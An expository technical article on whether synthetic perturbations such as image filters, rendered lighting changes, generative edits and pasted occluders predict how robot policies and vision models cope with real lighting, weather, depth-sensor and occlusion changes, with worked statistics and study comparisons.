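# Synthetic Perturbation Data as a Robustness Test for Robot Vision

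## What a synthetic perturbation test is and how it is checked

Many robots now rely on a policy, a learned system that turns camera images and other inputs into actions, such as moving an arm or a vehicle. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which engineers build on a pretrained vision-language model so that the robot can follow written instructions. Learned policies tend to work in surroundings that resemble their training data, but they can fail when the images change, for instance when someone switches off a lamp or a box hides half of a mug.

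Testing every change of this kind on a physical robot is slow because a person has to reset the scene after each attempt, so engineers often make the change artificially. A synthetic perturbation is a controlled change to an image or a simulated scene, made by a filter, a renderer or an image-editing model. The one thing it changes, such as light colour or camera position, is the perturbation factor, and the strength of the change is its severity. The tester compares the policy's success under the perturbation with its success in the nominal condition, which is the unperturbed setting close to the training data.

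However, people want to know how the robot will cope with natural distribution shift, which means differences between training and deployment data that arise in the world without a tester generating them. Most of the differences discussed here are covariate shifts, in which the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while the right answer for a given input, p(y | x), stays the same. For example, a yellow lamp changes the pixels in an image of a mug but doesn't change the correct grasp.

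A synthetic test can raise a false alarm, showing a failure that does not occur in reality, or it can miss a failure that does. How much either error matters depends on which of three claims the tester makes. The first is that the test ranks systems correctly, so the policy with the better score is also the better one on the real robot. The second is that it ranks conditions correctly, so if occlusion does more harm than dim light in the test, it does so in reality too. The third and most demanding is that it predicts the size of a failure. The first claim alone is enough for a developer choosing between two policies, but not for someone deciding whether a robot is safe to run in a dim stairwell.

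### One test from start to finish

In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, a VLA, on household chores in a simulated kitchen. A policy that already fails without perturbations has little room to get worse, so they first screened 16 tasks and kept those in which the policy succeeded in at least 12 of 20 unperturbed attempts. Four tasks passed: soaking a pan, rinsing a sink, stacking bowls in a cabinet and washing lettuce. Two other VLAs had only one and two successes in 40 unperturbed attempts on these tasks, and the team did not test them under perturbations.

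They then chose four factors to vary: the light, the angle of the external cameras, the starting position of the robot's base, and blur. For light, they multiplied the simulator's diffuse and ambient light by 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4. Everything else stayed the same, including the objects, the instruction and the random seed that controls variation in the policy.

The choice of severity levels deserves the most suspicion, since a tester can break nearly any policy by making a perturbation severe enough. Wang and colleagues fixed their levels after choosing the tasks but before scoring any perturbed attempts. They generated 156 starting scenes, checked that each one was valid and that the images grew darker or blurrier as intended, and froze the settings. This rules out tuning the severities to the results, but it does not make them comparable across factors. As the paper warns, light at 0.4 of normal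 and a camera turn of up to 10 degrees are both labeled "level 3", but the shared label does not mean they are equally severe. A finding that one factor hurts performance more than another therefore depends on the levels as well as the policy, unless the tester ties the levels to how much each factor varies where the robot will work.

The policy then attempted each of the four tasks from 20 fixed starting situations, once in the nominal condition and once under each of the 12 perturbed ones, for a total of 1,040 attempts, or rollouts. The drop is the nominal success rate minus the success rate under the perturbation, here averaged over the four tasks.

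| Condition | Success rate | Drop | 95% interval for the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.738 | | |
| Light × 0.8 | 0.725 | 0.012 | −0.075 to 0.100 |
| Light × 0.6 | 0.762 | −0.025 | −0.112 to 0.062 |
| Light × 0.4 | 0.713 | 0.025 | −0.075 to 0.125 |
| Blur, level 1 | 0.550 | 0.188 | 0.063 to 0.313 |
| Blur, level 2 | 0.225 | 0.513 | 0.388 to 0.638 |
| Blur, level 3 | 0.000 | 0.738 | 0.638 to 0.825 |

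All three intervals for light include zero, while strong blur stopped the policy altogether. Individual outcomes can change even when the overall drop is near zero. At the dimmest setting, 10 of the 80 matched attempts changed from success to failure and 8 changed from failure to success, for a net drop of 2 in 80. Stronger perturbations also didn't always produce larger drops. Turning the camera lowered the success rate by 0.188 at the middle level and 0.138 at the strongest, although the two intervals overlap so widely that chance could explain the reversal.

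The study tests only one policy, so it can rank conditions but not systems. That ranking applies to the chosen severities in one simulator. Wang and colleagues leave open whether a dim kitchen would reduce the same policy's performance on a real arm.

### Four ways to make the change

The easiest method is a pixel filter, which alters a finished picture. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) uses 38 such corruptions, including noise, blur, simulated fog and snow, and JPEG compression. Filters are exactly repeatable and work on any photograph. But they act only after light has passed through the camera's lens and sensor and the camera has made several automatic corrections. A filter that darkens every pixel equally also cannot move a shadow, as a real change in lighting can.

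*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested whether gains on digital filters carry over to real photographs. The team showed 2,000 images on a screen in a dark room and took about 202,000 photographs of them, with the ceiling lamps on or off and with different settings for sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. They then trained an image classifier with heavy digital augmentation, meaning artificially altered copies of its training pictures. Compared with lighter augmentation, this raised accuracy on ImageNet-C, a standard set of pixel filters, from 51.7% to 57.4%, but accuracy on the real photographs fell slightly, from 50.4% to 49.1%. A glowing screen is an odd stand-in for a solid object. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes a successor dataset that uses printed pictures under six kinds of lighting instead.

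Rendered scenes come from a three-dimensional model, so an added obstacle hides whatever part of the object is behind it, and a lamp from the side casts a shadow. The lighting tests in *RoboLab* (2026) include shadows that shift as the robot moves, changes of colour temperature and a 500-fold range of intensity. Success stayed between 90% and 100% throughout. Engineers also use deliberately varied renderings for training, a practice called domain randomization.

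Renderers tend to leave out effects that arise in the camera. A simulated camera has no automatic exposure or lens flare (the haze and streaks that a bright source produces inside a lens) unless someone models them. *FlareX* (2025) shows photographs in which flare causes an object detector to miss bicycles and motorcycles, or to label a bicycle as a motorcycle. These examples show that the failure happens, but not how often.

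Depth cameras, which many robots use to measure distance, widen the gap between simulation and reality. A simulator can compute the exact distance to a drinking glass, but a real sensor often returns no reading, or one distorted by what lies behind the glass. In *MIR-Depth* (2026), which used a depth camera on a robot's wrist, some methods for filling in missing depth spread those false background readings across hollow containers, and the resulting grasps would have driven the gripper into the table. *HDCNet* (2025) reports five grasp attempts on each of nine transparent or reflective objects, of which 7 of 45 (15.6%) succeeded without depth repair and 34 of 45 (75.6%) with it. In *Masked Depth Modeling for Spatial Perception* (2026), a robot hand could not grasp a transparent storage box at all using raw depth, but succeeded in half of 20 attempts using a repaired depth map. None of these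 experiments compared a simulator with reality, but a simulation with a perfect depth sensor gives the policy cleaner input than even the repaired maps do, and would very probably miss such failures.

A third method is to build a simulated copy of a real workspace. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) did this for two common robot set-ups and called the result SIMPLER. They used an image-repair tool to erase the robot and objects from a frame of real video, then laid the simulated robot and objects over the remaining background. They also applied real surface textures to the simulated objects and tuned the simulated joints until the arm reproduced recorded movements.

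The background photograph includes real clutter and lighting, but simulated objects cannot cast shadows on it, and the method works only with a fixed camera. The simulated copy can also introduce an unintended perturbation. Octo-Base, one of the policies, succeeded in 0% of attempts when the simulated arm had its original colours and in 29.3% with one of the retouched versions. A test using only the original arm would have recorded total failure because of how the arm was coloured in the simulation.

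Finally, a generative image-editing model can alter a real photograph, for example by relighting it or adding an object. The scene keeps its real detail, but the edit isn't based on a physical calculation, so shadows may be missing, and the model may change more than the one factor the tester intended. *Physically-based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) offers indirect evidence of the biases this can cause. It compared policies trained on images from IC-Light, a generative relighting model, with policies trained on images relit by a physical calculation, and ran them on a real arm under lights that were new to them. The IC-Light policies did comparatively poorly under everyday lighting, such as strong side light or dim rooms, and better under pure red, green and blue lamps, possibly because IC-Light's images look more like scenes lit by those lamps. A robustness test built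 from the same images would have the same bias.

### A measured omission: exposure control

In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, Cowling (2026) trained four policies on the same 50 demonstrations of a small robot arm putting a green ball into a basket. Each policy made ten attempts in normal room light (about 520 lux) and ten in dim light (about 45 lux). The policies succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts in normal light and 19 of 40 in dim light.

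The cameras' automatic exposure and automatic white balance most likely compensated for the dimmer light before the policies received any image, so the result may not show that the policies tolerate darkness. Room light fell by a factor of 11.5, but in the recorded video the front camera's images were only 3% darker and the wrist camera's 19% darker. Cowling did not lock the exposure for comparison, so this explanation is an inference from the images and the settings. The two light levels were also tested on different days with different sources (ceiling lamps on one day, screened daylight on the other), and with so few attempts a real drop of ten points could have gone unnoticed.

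After correcting for the way image files encode brightness, Cowling estimates that the front images received about 7% less light and the wrist images about 38% less. The strongest light setting in RoboCasa-Shift removes 60%, if a rendered picture dims in proportion to the simulated lamps. That simulated change looks modest next to an elevenfold change in a real room, but it would darken the policy's images more. A simulator without exposure control may therefore raise false alarms about dim rooms, though images from a robot with locked exposure would show the full change.

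Automatic exposure does not fully solve the problem either. In the screen photographs of Baek and colleagues, switching the ceiling lamps on or off changed accuracy by only 2.4 to 4.4 points under automatic exposure, compared with as much as 18.2 points under some fixed settings. But the classifiers did poorly on the automatically exposed pictures. A standard ResNet-50 reached 32.2% accuracy on them, compared with 80.1% with the best manual setting. Automatic exposure is designed to produce pictures that look good to people, so it can keep the image steady when the room lighting changes and still leave it far from the training data.

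### Measuring agreement with the real robot

Checking a synthetic test requires paired trials, in which a simulated trial and a real trial match each other in task, layout and condition. The result is a list of simulated scores s₁ … sₙ and real scores t₁ … tₙ, where each entry may stand for a policy, a condition or a combination of the two. Sim-to-real correlation is the general name for how closely the two lists rise and fall together. Several measures are in use:

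- Pearson r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²], where s̄ and t̄ are the averages. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well a straight line links the lists.
- R squared is the share of the variation in the real scores that a fitted line accounts for. For an ordinary least-squares line with one predictor it equals r².
- Spearman rank correlation is Pearson r computed on the ranks of the scores instead of the scores themselves.
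- Mean absolute error = (1/n) Σ |sᵢ − tᵢ|, the average distance between a simulated score and its real partner.
- Mean Maximum Rank Violation (MMRV) = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |tᵢ − tⱼ| · vᵢⱼ, where vᵢⱼ is 1 if simulation and reality put i and j in a different order and 0 otherwise.

Li and colleagues introduced MMRV because the two correlations can mislead when policies perform about equally well. Pearson r can then change a lot because of small differences in real performance that are mostly noise. Spearman falls by the same amount whenever the same two ranks are swapped, whether the policies are one point apart or fifty. For each policy, MMRV takes the largest gap in real success rate between it and any policy it is ranked in the wrong order with, then averages these gaps over all policies. A value of zero means no policies are swapped. MMRV does not measure whether the scores themselves are right,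 which suits its purpose of choosing between policies.

An invented example shows how far these measures can diverge. Two policies face two factors, in simulation and on a real robot.

| Policy and factor | Simulated success | Real success | Simulated minus real |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, changed light | 0.60 | 0.35 | +0.25 |
| A, occlusion | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| B, changed light | 0.40 | 0.15 | +0.25 |
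| B, occlusion | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

Policy A beats policy B under both factors in simulation and in reality. Simulation therefore ranks the policies correctly, and MMRV across them is 0 for each factor. But it ranks the factors in the wrong order, because both policies do worse under occlusion in simulation and worse under changed light in reality. MMRV across the factors is 0.15 for each policy. The mean absolute error is 0.175, with simulation overestimating performance under changed light and underestimating it under occlusion.

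When the four points are pooled, the simulated scores deviate from their average of 0.40 by 0.20, 0, 0 and −0.20, and the real ones from their average of 0.325 by 0.025, 0.175, −0.175 and −0.025. The products sum to 0.01, so r = 0.01 / √(0.08 × 0.0625), or about 0.14. R squared is 0.02, and Spearman, with its tied middle ranks, is about 0.32. Judging by r alone, a developer would discard a simulator that picks the better policy every time. But trusting the simulator for that reason would lead the developer to spend the budget on occlusion when the lamps were the problem. Pooling can also make a simulator look too good, because r will rise if some very weak and very strong policies are added, even though the order of the factors remains wrong.

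*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five VLAs on nine tabletop tasks in three simulators and on a real arm. In one simulator, VLA-Arena, the ranking of the VLAs under reworded instructions matched the real-arm ranking exactly (a Spearman correlation of 1.0), but under visual changes such as blur and altered light, the correlation was 0.0. The most damaging type of change also differed. Unfamiliar objects did the most damage on the real arm, but in VLA-Arena changed layouts did, with unfamiliar objects a distant second.

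To compare conditions, the study rescales each policy's results so that its least damaging condition scores 0 and its most damaging one scores 1. This removes differences in overall success, which is sensible for checking the order of conditions. But results can agree closely on this scale despite large errors in the drop in success, so close agreement cannot support a claim about the size of a failure.

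### The noise in small real tests

Simulated attempts are cheap and real ones are not, so the real half of a comparison usually rests on few trials. Suppose a robot succeeds in 13 of 20. The observed rate is 65%, but the true rate could be quite different. A common way to express this is the Wilson interval,

(p + z²/2n ± z√[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n the number of trials and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.65 and n = 20 it runs from about 43% to 82%. A drop fares worse, because it is the difference between two uncertain rates. If the robot then succeeds in 9 of 20 attempts under changed light, the observed drop is 20 points, and Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals, puts it anywhere from −10 to +46.

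Cowling saw this noise directly because an operator mistakenly ran the same block of ten dim-light attempts twice with one policy, ten minutes apart. The policy succeeded seven times in each block, but the outcomes matched at only six of the ten ball positions, about what chance alone would produce. By the paper's calculation, ten attempts per condition would have a probability of only about 0.12 of detecting a fall in success rate from 70% to 40%.

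*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* used 20 simulated but only 5 real rollouts for each combination of policy, task and type of change. Over nine tasks, that gives about 45 real rollouts for each policy and type of change, so a success rate near 50% is uncertain by roughly 14 points either way. Policies whose success rates differ by less than that can change rank by chance. Noise in the real scores also tends to pull the correlation towards zero, so a low r may be due to the simulator or to too few real trials.

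## Image filters compared with natural changes in photographs and road scenes

Comparisons between filtered and real photographs suffer much less from small samples than robot trials do, and they can cover many more systems. But the two best-known comparisons reach opposite conclusions. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) found that resistance to filters does little to predict resistance to natural changes. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) concluded that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy. Much of the disagreement arises because the two teams correlated different quantities.

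### Classifiers on new photographs

Taori and colleagues gathered 204 classifiers built for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Of these, 78 were standard models whose developers had made no special effort at robustness. Most of the others came from developers who had added altered images to the training set, changed the network's design or used far more training data. The team ran the classifiers on its filters, averaging over five severities, and on seven natural distribution shifts made up of unmodified images:

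- ImageNetV2, a new test set whose makers repeated the original ImageNet collection procedure.
- ObjectNet, which shows objects in many scenes, often rotated or from unusual viewpoints.
- Single frames from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust (two shifts).
- Groups of neighbouring frames from the same two collections, where a classifier scores only if it labels every frame in the group correctly (two more shifts).
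- ImageNet-A, photographs from the web that a standard ResNet-50 had labelled wrongly.

Among the standard models, accuracy on the original test set closely predicted accuracy on the new photographs. The fitted line had an R squared of 1.00 for ImageNetV2, 0.95 for ObjectNet and for the ImageNet-Vid-Robust frames, and 0.83 for the YTBB-Robust frames. A classifier with high accuracy on the original test set can therefore do well on new photographs without being more robust than other classifiers of similar accuracy.

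To separate the two, the team defined effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁(f) is the accuracy of classifier f on the original test set, and acc₂(f) is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function β gives the shifted accuracy expected of a standard model with the same original accuracy as f. To find β, the team converted each accuracy p to its logit, log[p / (1 − p)], which stretches the scale near 0 and 1. They then fitted a straight line to the standard models' results, separately for each natural shift.

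Suppose classifier A's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on new photographs and classifier B's falls from 90% to 76%. Suppose the line predicts 68% for a standard model that starts at 80%, and 80% for one that starts at 90%. Then ρ(A) = 0.75 − 0.68 = 0.07 and ρ(B) = 0.76 − 0.80 = −0.04. A has the higher effective robustness, but B is one percentage point more accurate on the new photographs.

The actual values of ρ on ImageNetV2 were small. The most accurate classifier in the study, an EfficientNet-L2 trained with 300 million extra images, scored 88.3% on ImageNet. The line predicted that its accuracy would drop by 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, but it dropped by 7.5, so its ρ was about 1.1 points. Another classifier trained on the same 300 million images had a ρ of −0.23.

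A classifier can also have a positive ρ and still be less accurate on the changed images than the untreated network. Adversarial training uses images with tiny pixel changes computed to mislead the network. Classifiers trained this way had an average ρ of 6.7 points on the neighbouring frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, but the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the ordinary network. Their ρ was positive only because their accuracy on ordinary photographs had fallen so far. The team therefore also reports relative robustness, τ = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f), which compares a treated classifier f′ directly with its untreated original f.

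### What the filters predicted

Taori and colleagues then left out the standard models and correlated the remaining classifiers' robustness to synthetic changes with their effective robustness to natural ones. For robustness averaged over the filters, Pearson r was 0.24 on ImageNetV2, −0.01 on ObjectNet, 0.61 on the ImageNet-Vid-Robust frames and 0.52 on the YTBB-Robust frames. For robustness to adversarial attacks, the values were −0.05, −0.26, 0.30 and 0.36, in the same order.

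ObjectNet, with its odd angles and varied backgrounds, is probably the closest of these natural shifts to what a household robot sees, and classifiers' results on filtered images did not predict their results on it. Filtered images were a better predictor of results on video frames, but even an r of 0.61 accounts for only 37% of the variation between classifiers.

The team also tested each filter separately, because an average over filters can hide a good one. The table gives some of the correlations in effective robustness for the public ImageNet-C versions of the filters.

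| Filter | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Single frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Neighbouring frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Snow | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Frost | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.64 |
| JPEG compression | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.80 |

No filter predicts well in every column, and a filter's name is a poor guide to what it predicts. JPEG compression is the best predictor here of stability from one video frame to the next, but it is close to useless for new photographs. The −0.64 correlation for fog is more surprising, because classifiers that resisted the fog filter better tended to be less stable across neighbouring frames. Adversarially trained networks may explain this, since they have high effective robustness on neighbouring frames but cope badly with lowered contrast, which fog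 causes. One unusual family of networks can therefore produce a strong positive or negative correlation across a mixed set.

Small details of how a tester applies a filter can also change the correlation. The ImageNet-C images are stored as compressed JPEG files. When the team applied its own version of the brightness filter without saving the images first, the correlation fell from 0.56 to 0.34 on ImageNetV2 and from 0.48 to 0.11 on ObjectNet. Some of the brightness filter's apparent value may therefore come from the compression or from other differences between the two versions.

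Fixing a synthetic failure may not fix the natural one, even if the two are well correlated. A classifier trained on images with altered colour saturation lost only 1 point under the saturation filter, compared with 12 for an ordinary network. On neighbouring video frames, it lost 18 points and the ordinary network lost 19. A developer who used the filter to measure progress would therefore have greatly overestimated the improvement on real video.

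The results were more encouraging on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Across all the non-standard classifiers, the correlation with filter robustness was again weak, at 0.35, but it was 0.76 among those built with robustness methods other than adversarial training, such as heavy image augmentation. One augmented ResNet-50 averaged 58.3% accuracy under the filters, compared with 41.6% for the ordinary version, and had an effective robustness (ρ) of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R. The same augmentation method gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Filters may predict performance well when the natural change mainly alters texture and style, as in paintings, and poorly when it alters viewpoint or background.

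These figures are for classifiers available in 2020. Only training on more diverse data improved effective robustness on several natural shifts, and it did not always help. Recent robot policies often start from vision-language models trained on far broader data than most of these classifiers, so the exact correlations may not apply to them.

### Choosing a better set of filters

If individual filters differ so much, a careful selection might predict robustness to natural changes better than a standard set. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) tested this idea with 40 candidate filters. They reasoned that many filters are near-duplicates. A test with five kinds of noise and one colour change mostly measures resistance to noise.

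To find filters that duplicate each other, Laugros and colleagues measured how much training on one filter helps with another. Suppose an ordinary network keeps 50% of its normal accuracy under noise and 60% under blur. A second network, trained on noise, keeps 90% under noise and 70% under blur. A third, trained on blur, keeps 60% under noise and 80% under blur. Training on noise gives half the improvement on blur that training on blur gives: (0.70 − 0.60) / (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.5. Training on blur gives a quarter of the improvement on noise that training on noise gives: (0.60 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.25. The overlap score is the average of the two, about 0.38, and any negative average is set to zero.

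They used these scores to sort the filters into six groups. Five correspond roughly to spatial changes, blur, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour, and the sixth is a mixture. As a check, they tested 21 classifiers on every filter. The classifiers' scores had an average correlation of 0.67 for two filters from the same group, compared with 0.10 for filters from different groups.

The team then drew 1,000 random selections of each type and compared them with five natural test sets, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. The average correlation with the natural sets was 0.67 for selections of six filters from only two groups, 0.72 for six filters from all six groups, and 0.75 for three filters from each group. Among selections of 12 filters, the average was 0.74 with two from each group and 0.68 for the most unbalanced selections.

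These gains are modest, and an existing set can do nearly as well. The established collections ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P averaged 0.65 and 0.70. The balanced selections had their largest advantage on ImageNet-R, where they averaged 0.71, compared with 0.44 and 0.57 for the established sets. On ImageNetV2, the established sets did better, with 0.86 and 0.92 compared with 0.79 for the balanced selections. Laugros and colleagues do not explain this reversal.

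The figures for ImageNetV2 are also far above the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found on the same photographs. The two studies used different classifiers and different scores. Laugros and colleagues correlated raw drops in accuracy, without adjusting for what clean accuracy alone would predict. These drops can depend on a classifier's overall quality. In the 2020 results, a standard ResNet-50 with 76.1% clean accuracy lost about 35 points under the average filter, while a stronger standard network with 83.7% lost about 22. If stronger networks also lose fewer points on new photographs, the two drops will correlate even when the filters measure nothing beyond general quality.

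Laugros and colleagues recognised the danger and state that the classifiers they compared had similar clean accuracy. But those classifiers range from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to a very large network with extra training data, and Taori and colleagues report ImageNet accuracies of about 62% and 84% for networks of those two kinds. Differences in general quality could therefore explain part of the higher correlations. They cannot easily explain why balanced selections of filters did better than lopsided ones, since the classifiers stayed the same throughout. The advice to spread filters across different kinds of change still seems sound.

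### Filters and real weather on the road

None of the natural image sets discussed so far isolates bad weather or darkness, which matter a great deal for vehicles and outdoor robots. Agnihotri and colleagues studied these conditions in semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel in an image as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They used networks trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes photographed in typical weather in 50 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries.

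To make the synthetic images, the team applied 15 common-corruption filters to the Cityscapes validation images. The filters cover noise, blur, snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast and several digital distortions. The team used severity 3 out of 5 for all of them, because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. The real images came from ACDC, a dataset of street scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow. The score was mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area where the prediction and the correct label overlap divided by the total area either covers, calculated for each class and then averaged.

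The table shows how closely the networks' scores on the filtered images followed their scores on the real images. The last column gives a rough 95% interval, calculated by Fisher's method with a sample size of 26, the number of combinations of network design and image-processing backbone that the paper lists for Cityscapes.

| Filter | Real condition in ACDC | Pearson r | R squared | Rough interval for r |
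|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All | 0.759 | 0.58 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.75 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.46 | 0.40 to 0.85 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 0.12 | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 0.07 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats the networks as independent, and many are larger and smaller versions of one design. Still, the networks clearly ranked much the same under the snow filter as in real snow, although the filtered pictures look quite unlike real snow to a person. The fog and brightness filters may have been almost useless for predicting how networks rank in real fog or at night.

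Results on the frost filter predicted results in real fog better than results on the fog filter did. The frost filter lays a partly transparent photograph of frost over the image, and Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that networks respond to this overlay in much the same way as to fog. That is possible, but the two intervals overlap widely. With 15 filters, at least one is also likely to match a given real condition by chance. A test on new networks would show whether the frost result holds.

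The team concludes from the average correlation of 0.759 that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing networks. They also write that "we do not need to go into the wild to capture images". The first claim has some support, but the second does not follow, because a correlation across networks doesn't show whether night is worse than snow or how far scores will fall in either.

Each filtered image is an altered Cityscapes photograph, whereas ACDC contains different photographs from similar regions. A network's ACDC score therefore reflects changes of scene as well as fog or darkness. This could lower the correlation even for a filter that reproduces its intended condition quite well.

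### Whether better networks explain the agreement

A strong segmentation network may do well under filters, in real snow and on clear days. The filter and snow scores in the road-scene result could then correlate even if the filter scores added no information beyond the clear-day scores. The same objection led to the measure of effective robustness.

Gu and colleagues found correlations near 0.95 between robustness on video and accuracy under colour changes such as brightness and saturation. In their 2020 study, Taori and colleagues used effective robustness instead and found correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.5. They give two possible reasons for the difference: the earlier analysis did not account for clean accuracy, and the two studies prepared their video data differently.

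Agnihotri and colleagues do not make this correction, and the results for individual networks appear as points on plots, without tables of scores from which a reader could calculate it. But a partial correlation shows how much could be at stake. It estimates how closely two scores agree once a third has been taken into account:

r_partial = (r_xy − r_xc · r_yc) / √[(1 − r_xc²)(1 − r_yc²)]

Here x is the score under the filters, y the score on ACDC and c the score on clean images. In the study, r_xy = 0.759. If clean scores had a correlation of 0.5 with each of the others, r_partial, which controls for c, would be 0.68 and the filters would still be informative. If both correlations were 0.8, it would fall to 0.33, and at 0.85 to 0.13. These three values are hypothetical, and the real correlations would determine how informative the filters are once clean scores are known.

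One of the two missing correlations is probably high. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same research group, covers 76 segmentation networks and 61 object detectors. It reports a strong positive correlation between performance on clean images and performance under the filters for both kinds of system. It does not report how well clean scores predict ACDC scores, but the group has released its evaluations and software, so other researchers may be able to calculate that correlation.

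The brightness results may point the other way. Most networks probably score about as well under a moderate change in brightness as they do on clean images. If so, the correlation of 0.270 between brightness-filter scores and night scores suggests that general quality is a poor guide to performance in the dark, though it could still explain much of the agreement for snow.

The larger benchmark also concludes that filters can stand in for real conditions. It relies on the same comparison between Cityscapes and ACDC and refers readers to the earlier paper for details, so it is not independent confirmation. The newest segmentation networks in that comparison date from 2023.

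The objection matters less to a developer who only wants to pick the best of several networks. A test that picks the right network is useful even if it does so by measuring general quality. But an ordinary clean test set might pick the same network with less work. The filters are worth running for this purpose only if they lead to a better choice, and neither Agnihotri and colleagues nor the larger benchmark tests whether they do.

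### What the filters leave out

The correlation for night may be only 0.270 because the brightness filter lightens the image, as its name suggests, whereas night darkens it. Agnihotri and colleagues do not describe which way the filter shifts the image. Even a darkening filter would leave out dazzling headlights, patchy lamplight and automatic exposure. The weak correlation is evidence against using this particular filter for night, but it does not show that every synthetic version of night would fail.

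The problem with the fog filter is probably distance. Real fog hides a far-off car more than a nearby kerb, but a filter that works on a flat image has no information about how far away each object is. ACDC also includes rain, which none of the 15 filters imitates, so using their average means comparing how networks perform in real rain with their scores under noise, blur and the other filters.

Another set of filters, 3D Common Corruptions, estimates the depth of the scene and uses it to produce more realistic fog, motion blur and lighting. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* tested object detectors with both the flat and the depth-based filters, and the detectors' average scores under the two sets correlated strongly. The paper suggests that researchers who only want to compare detectors can usually skip the depth-based set, which takes more computation.

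The same experiment shows the risk of testing with flat filters alone. Under most filters, the detectors kept reasonable scores, though well below their scores on clean images. Under depth-based fog and two kinds of depth-based motion blur, they seemed to fail completely. A developer who ran only the flat filters could have chosen the right detector without learning of these failures. Both kinds of filter are synthetic, so the experiment doesn't show whether real fog would cause the same failure.

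## Artificial and real occlusion

Fog and noise filters make a car harder to see, but they do not simulate occlusion, in which one object blocks the view of another, such as a van parked in front of the car. Occlusion is harder to imitate than it looks. A hidden pixel carries no information about the target whatever covers it, but the covering object also adds pixels of its own, which depend heavily on how the tester creates the occluder.

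A grey box pasted onto a photograph has straight edges, a uniform surface and no relation to the scene. A cut-out of a real object has a natural outline, but it may float in mid-air at the wrong size, and it casts no shadow on the table. A network might learn to ignore occluders this obvious, or their odd edges might confuse it more than a real object would. Real occluders often resemble the object behind them, as when one mug stands in front of another, and they tend to hide particular parts, such as the lower half. A renderer can produce correct shadows and perspective, but someone still has to choose the occluders and their positions.

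On a robot, occlusion also changes during the task. Moving the arm may give a wrist camera a view past a box, while the arm can block a fixed camera's view of a mug just as the gripper reaches it. A test on single photographs includes neither effect.

### The same classifiers behind pasted and real occluders

*Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Image Recognition Under Occlusion (IRUO) dataset to compare artificial and real occlusion directly. The dataset holds about 88,000 images in 23 classes, such as parrots and zebras, cropped from videos. Each image has one of three labels: no occlusion, up to 50% of the object hidden, or more than 50% hidden. To make artificial versions, the researchers covered objects in the unoccluded images with white, black, noisy or zebra-patterned boxes, or with objects cut from other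 photographs. They tested seven types of network, some with several training methods, for 14 set-ups in all. The final training for every set-up used only unoccluded images.

The table shows the accuracy of five of the networks. The newest, Swin, dates from 2021.

| Network | No occlusion | Real, up to 50% | Pasted objects, up to 50% | Real, over 50% | Pasted objects, over 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
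| Swin | 89.1% | 75.1% | 85.5% | 59.4% | 69.8% |
| DeiT | 86.2% | 72.9% | 84.2% | 57.4% | 73.1% |
| ViT | 80.0% | 65.9% | 37.6% | 47.7% | 35.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.3% | 65.1% | 58.7% | 46.8% | 41.3% |
| VGG-16 | 75.5% | 60.9% | 59.3% | 43.0% | 48.0% |

Real occlusion of up to 50% lowered the scores of all five networks by 13 to 15 points. Pasted objects lowered DeiT's score by 2 points and ViT's by 42. The artificial test therefore greatly underestimated DeiT's loss under real occlusion and greatly overestimated ViT's.

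Some of this mismatch may come from differences between the real and altered images. The 0 to 50% band is wide, so the real occluders could hide more on average than the pasted ones. The real images also show different scenes from the altered ones, as with Cityscapes and ACDC. Neither difference easily explains why ViT did so much worse than similar networks under every artificial occluder but not under real ones.

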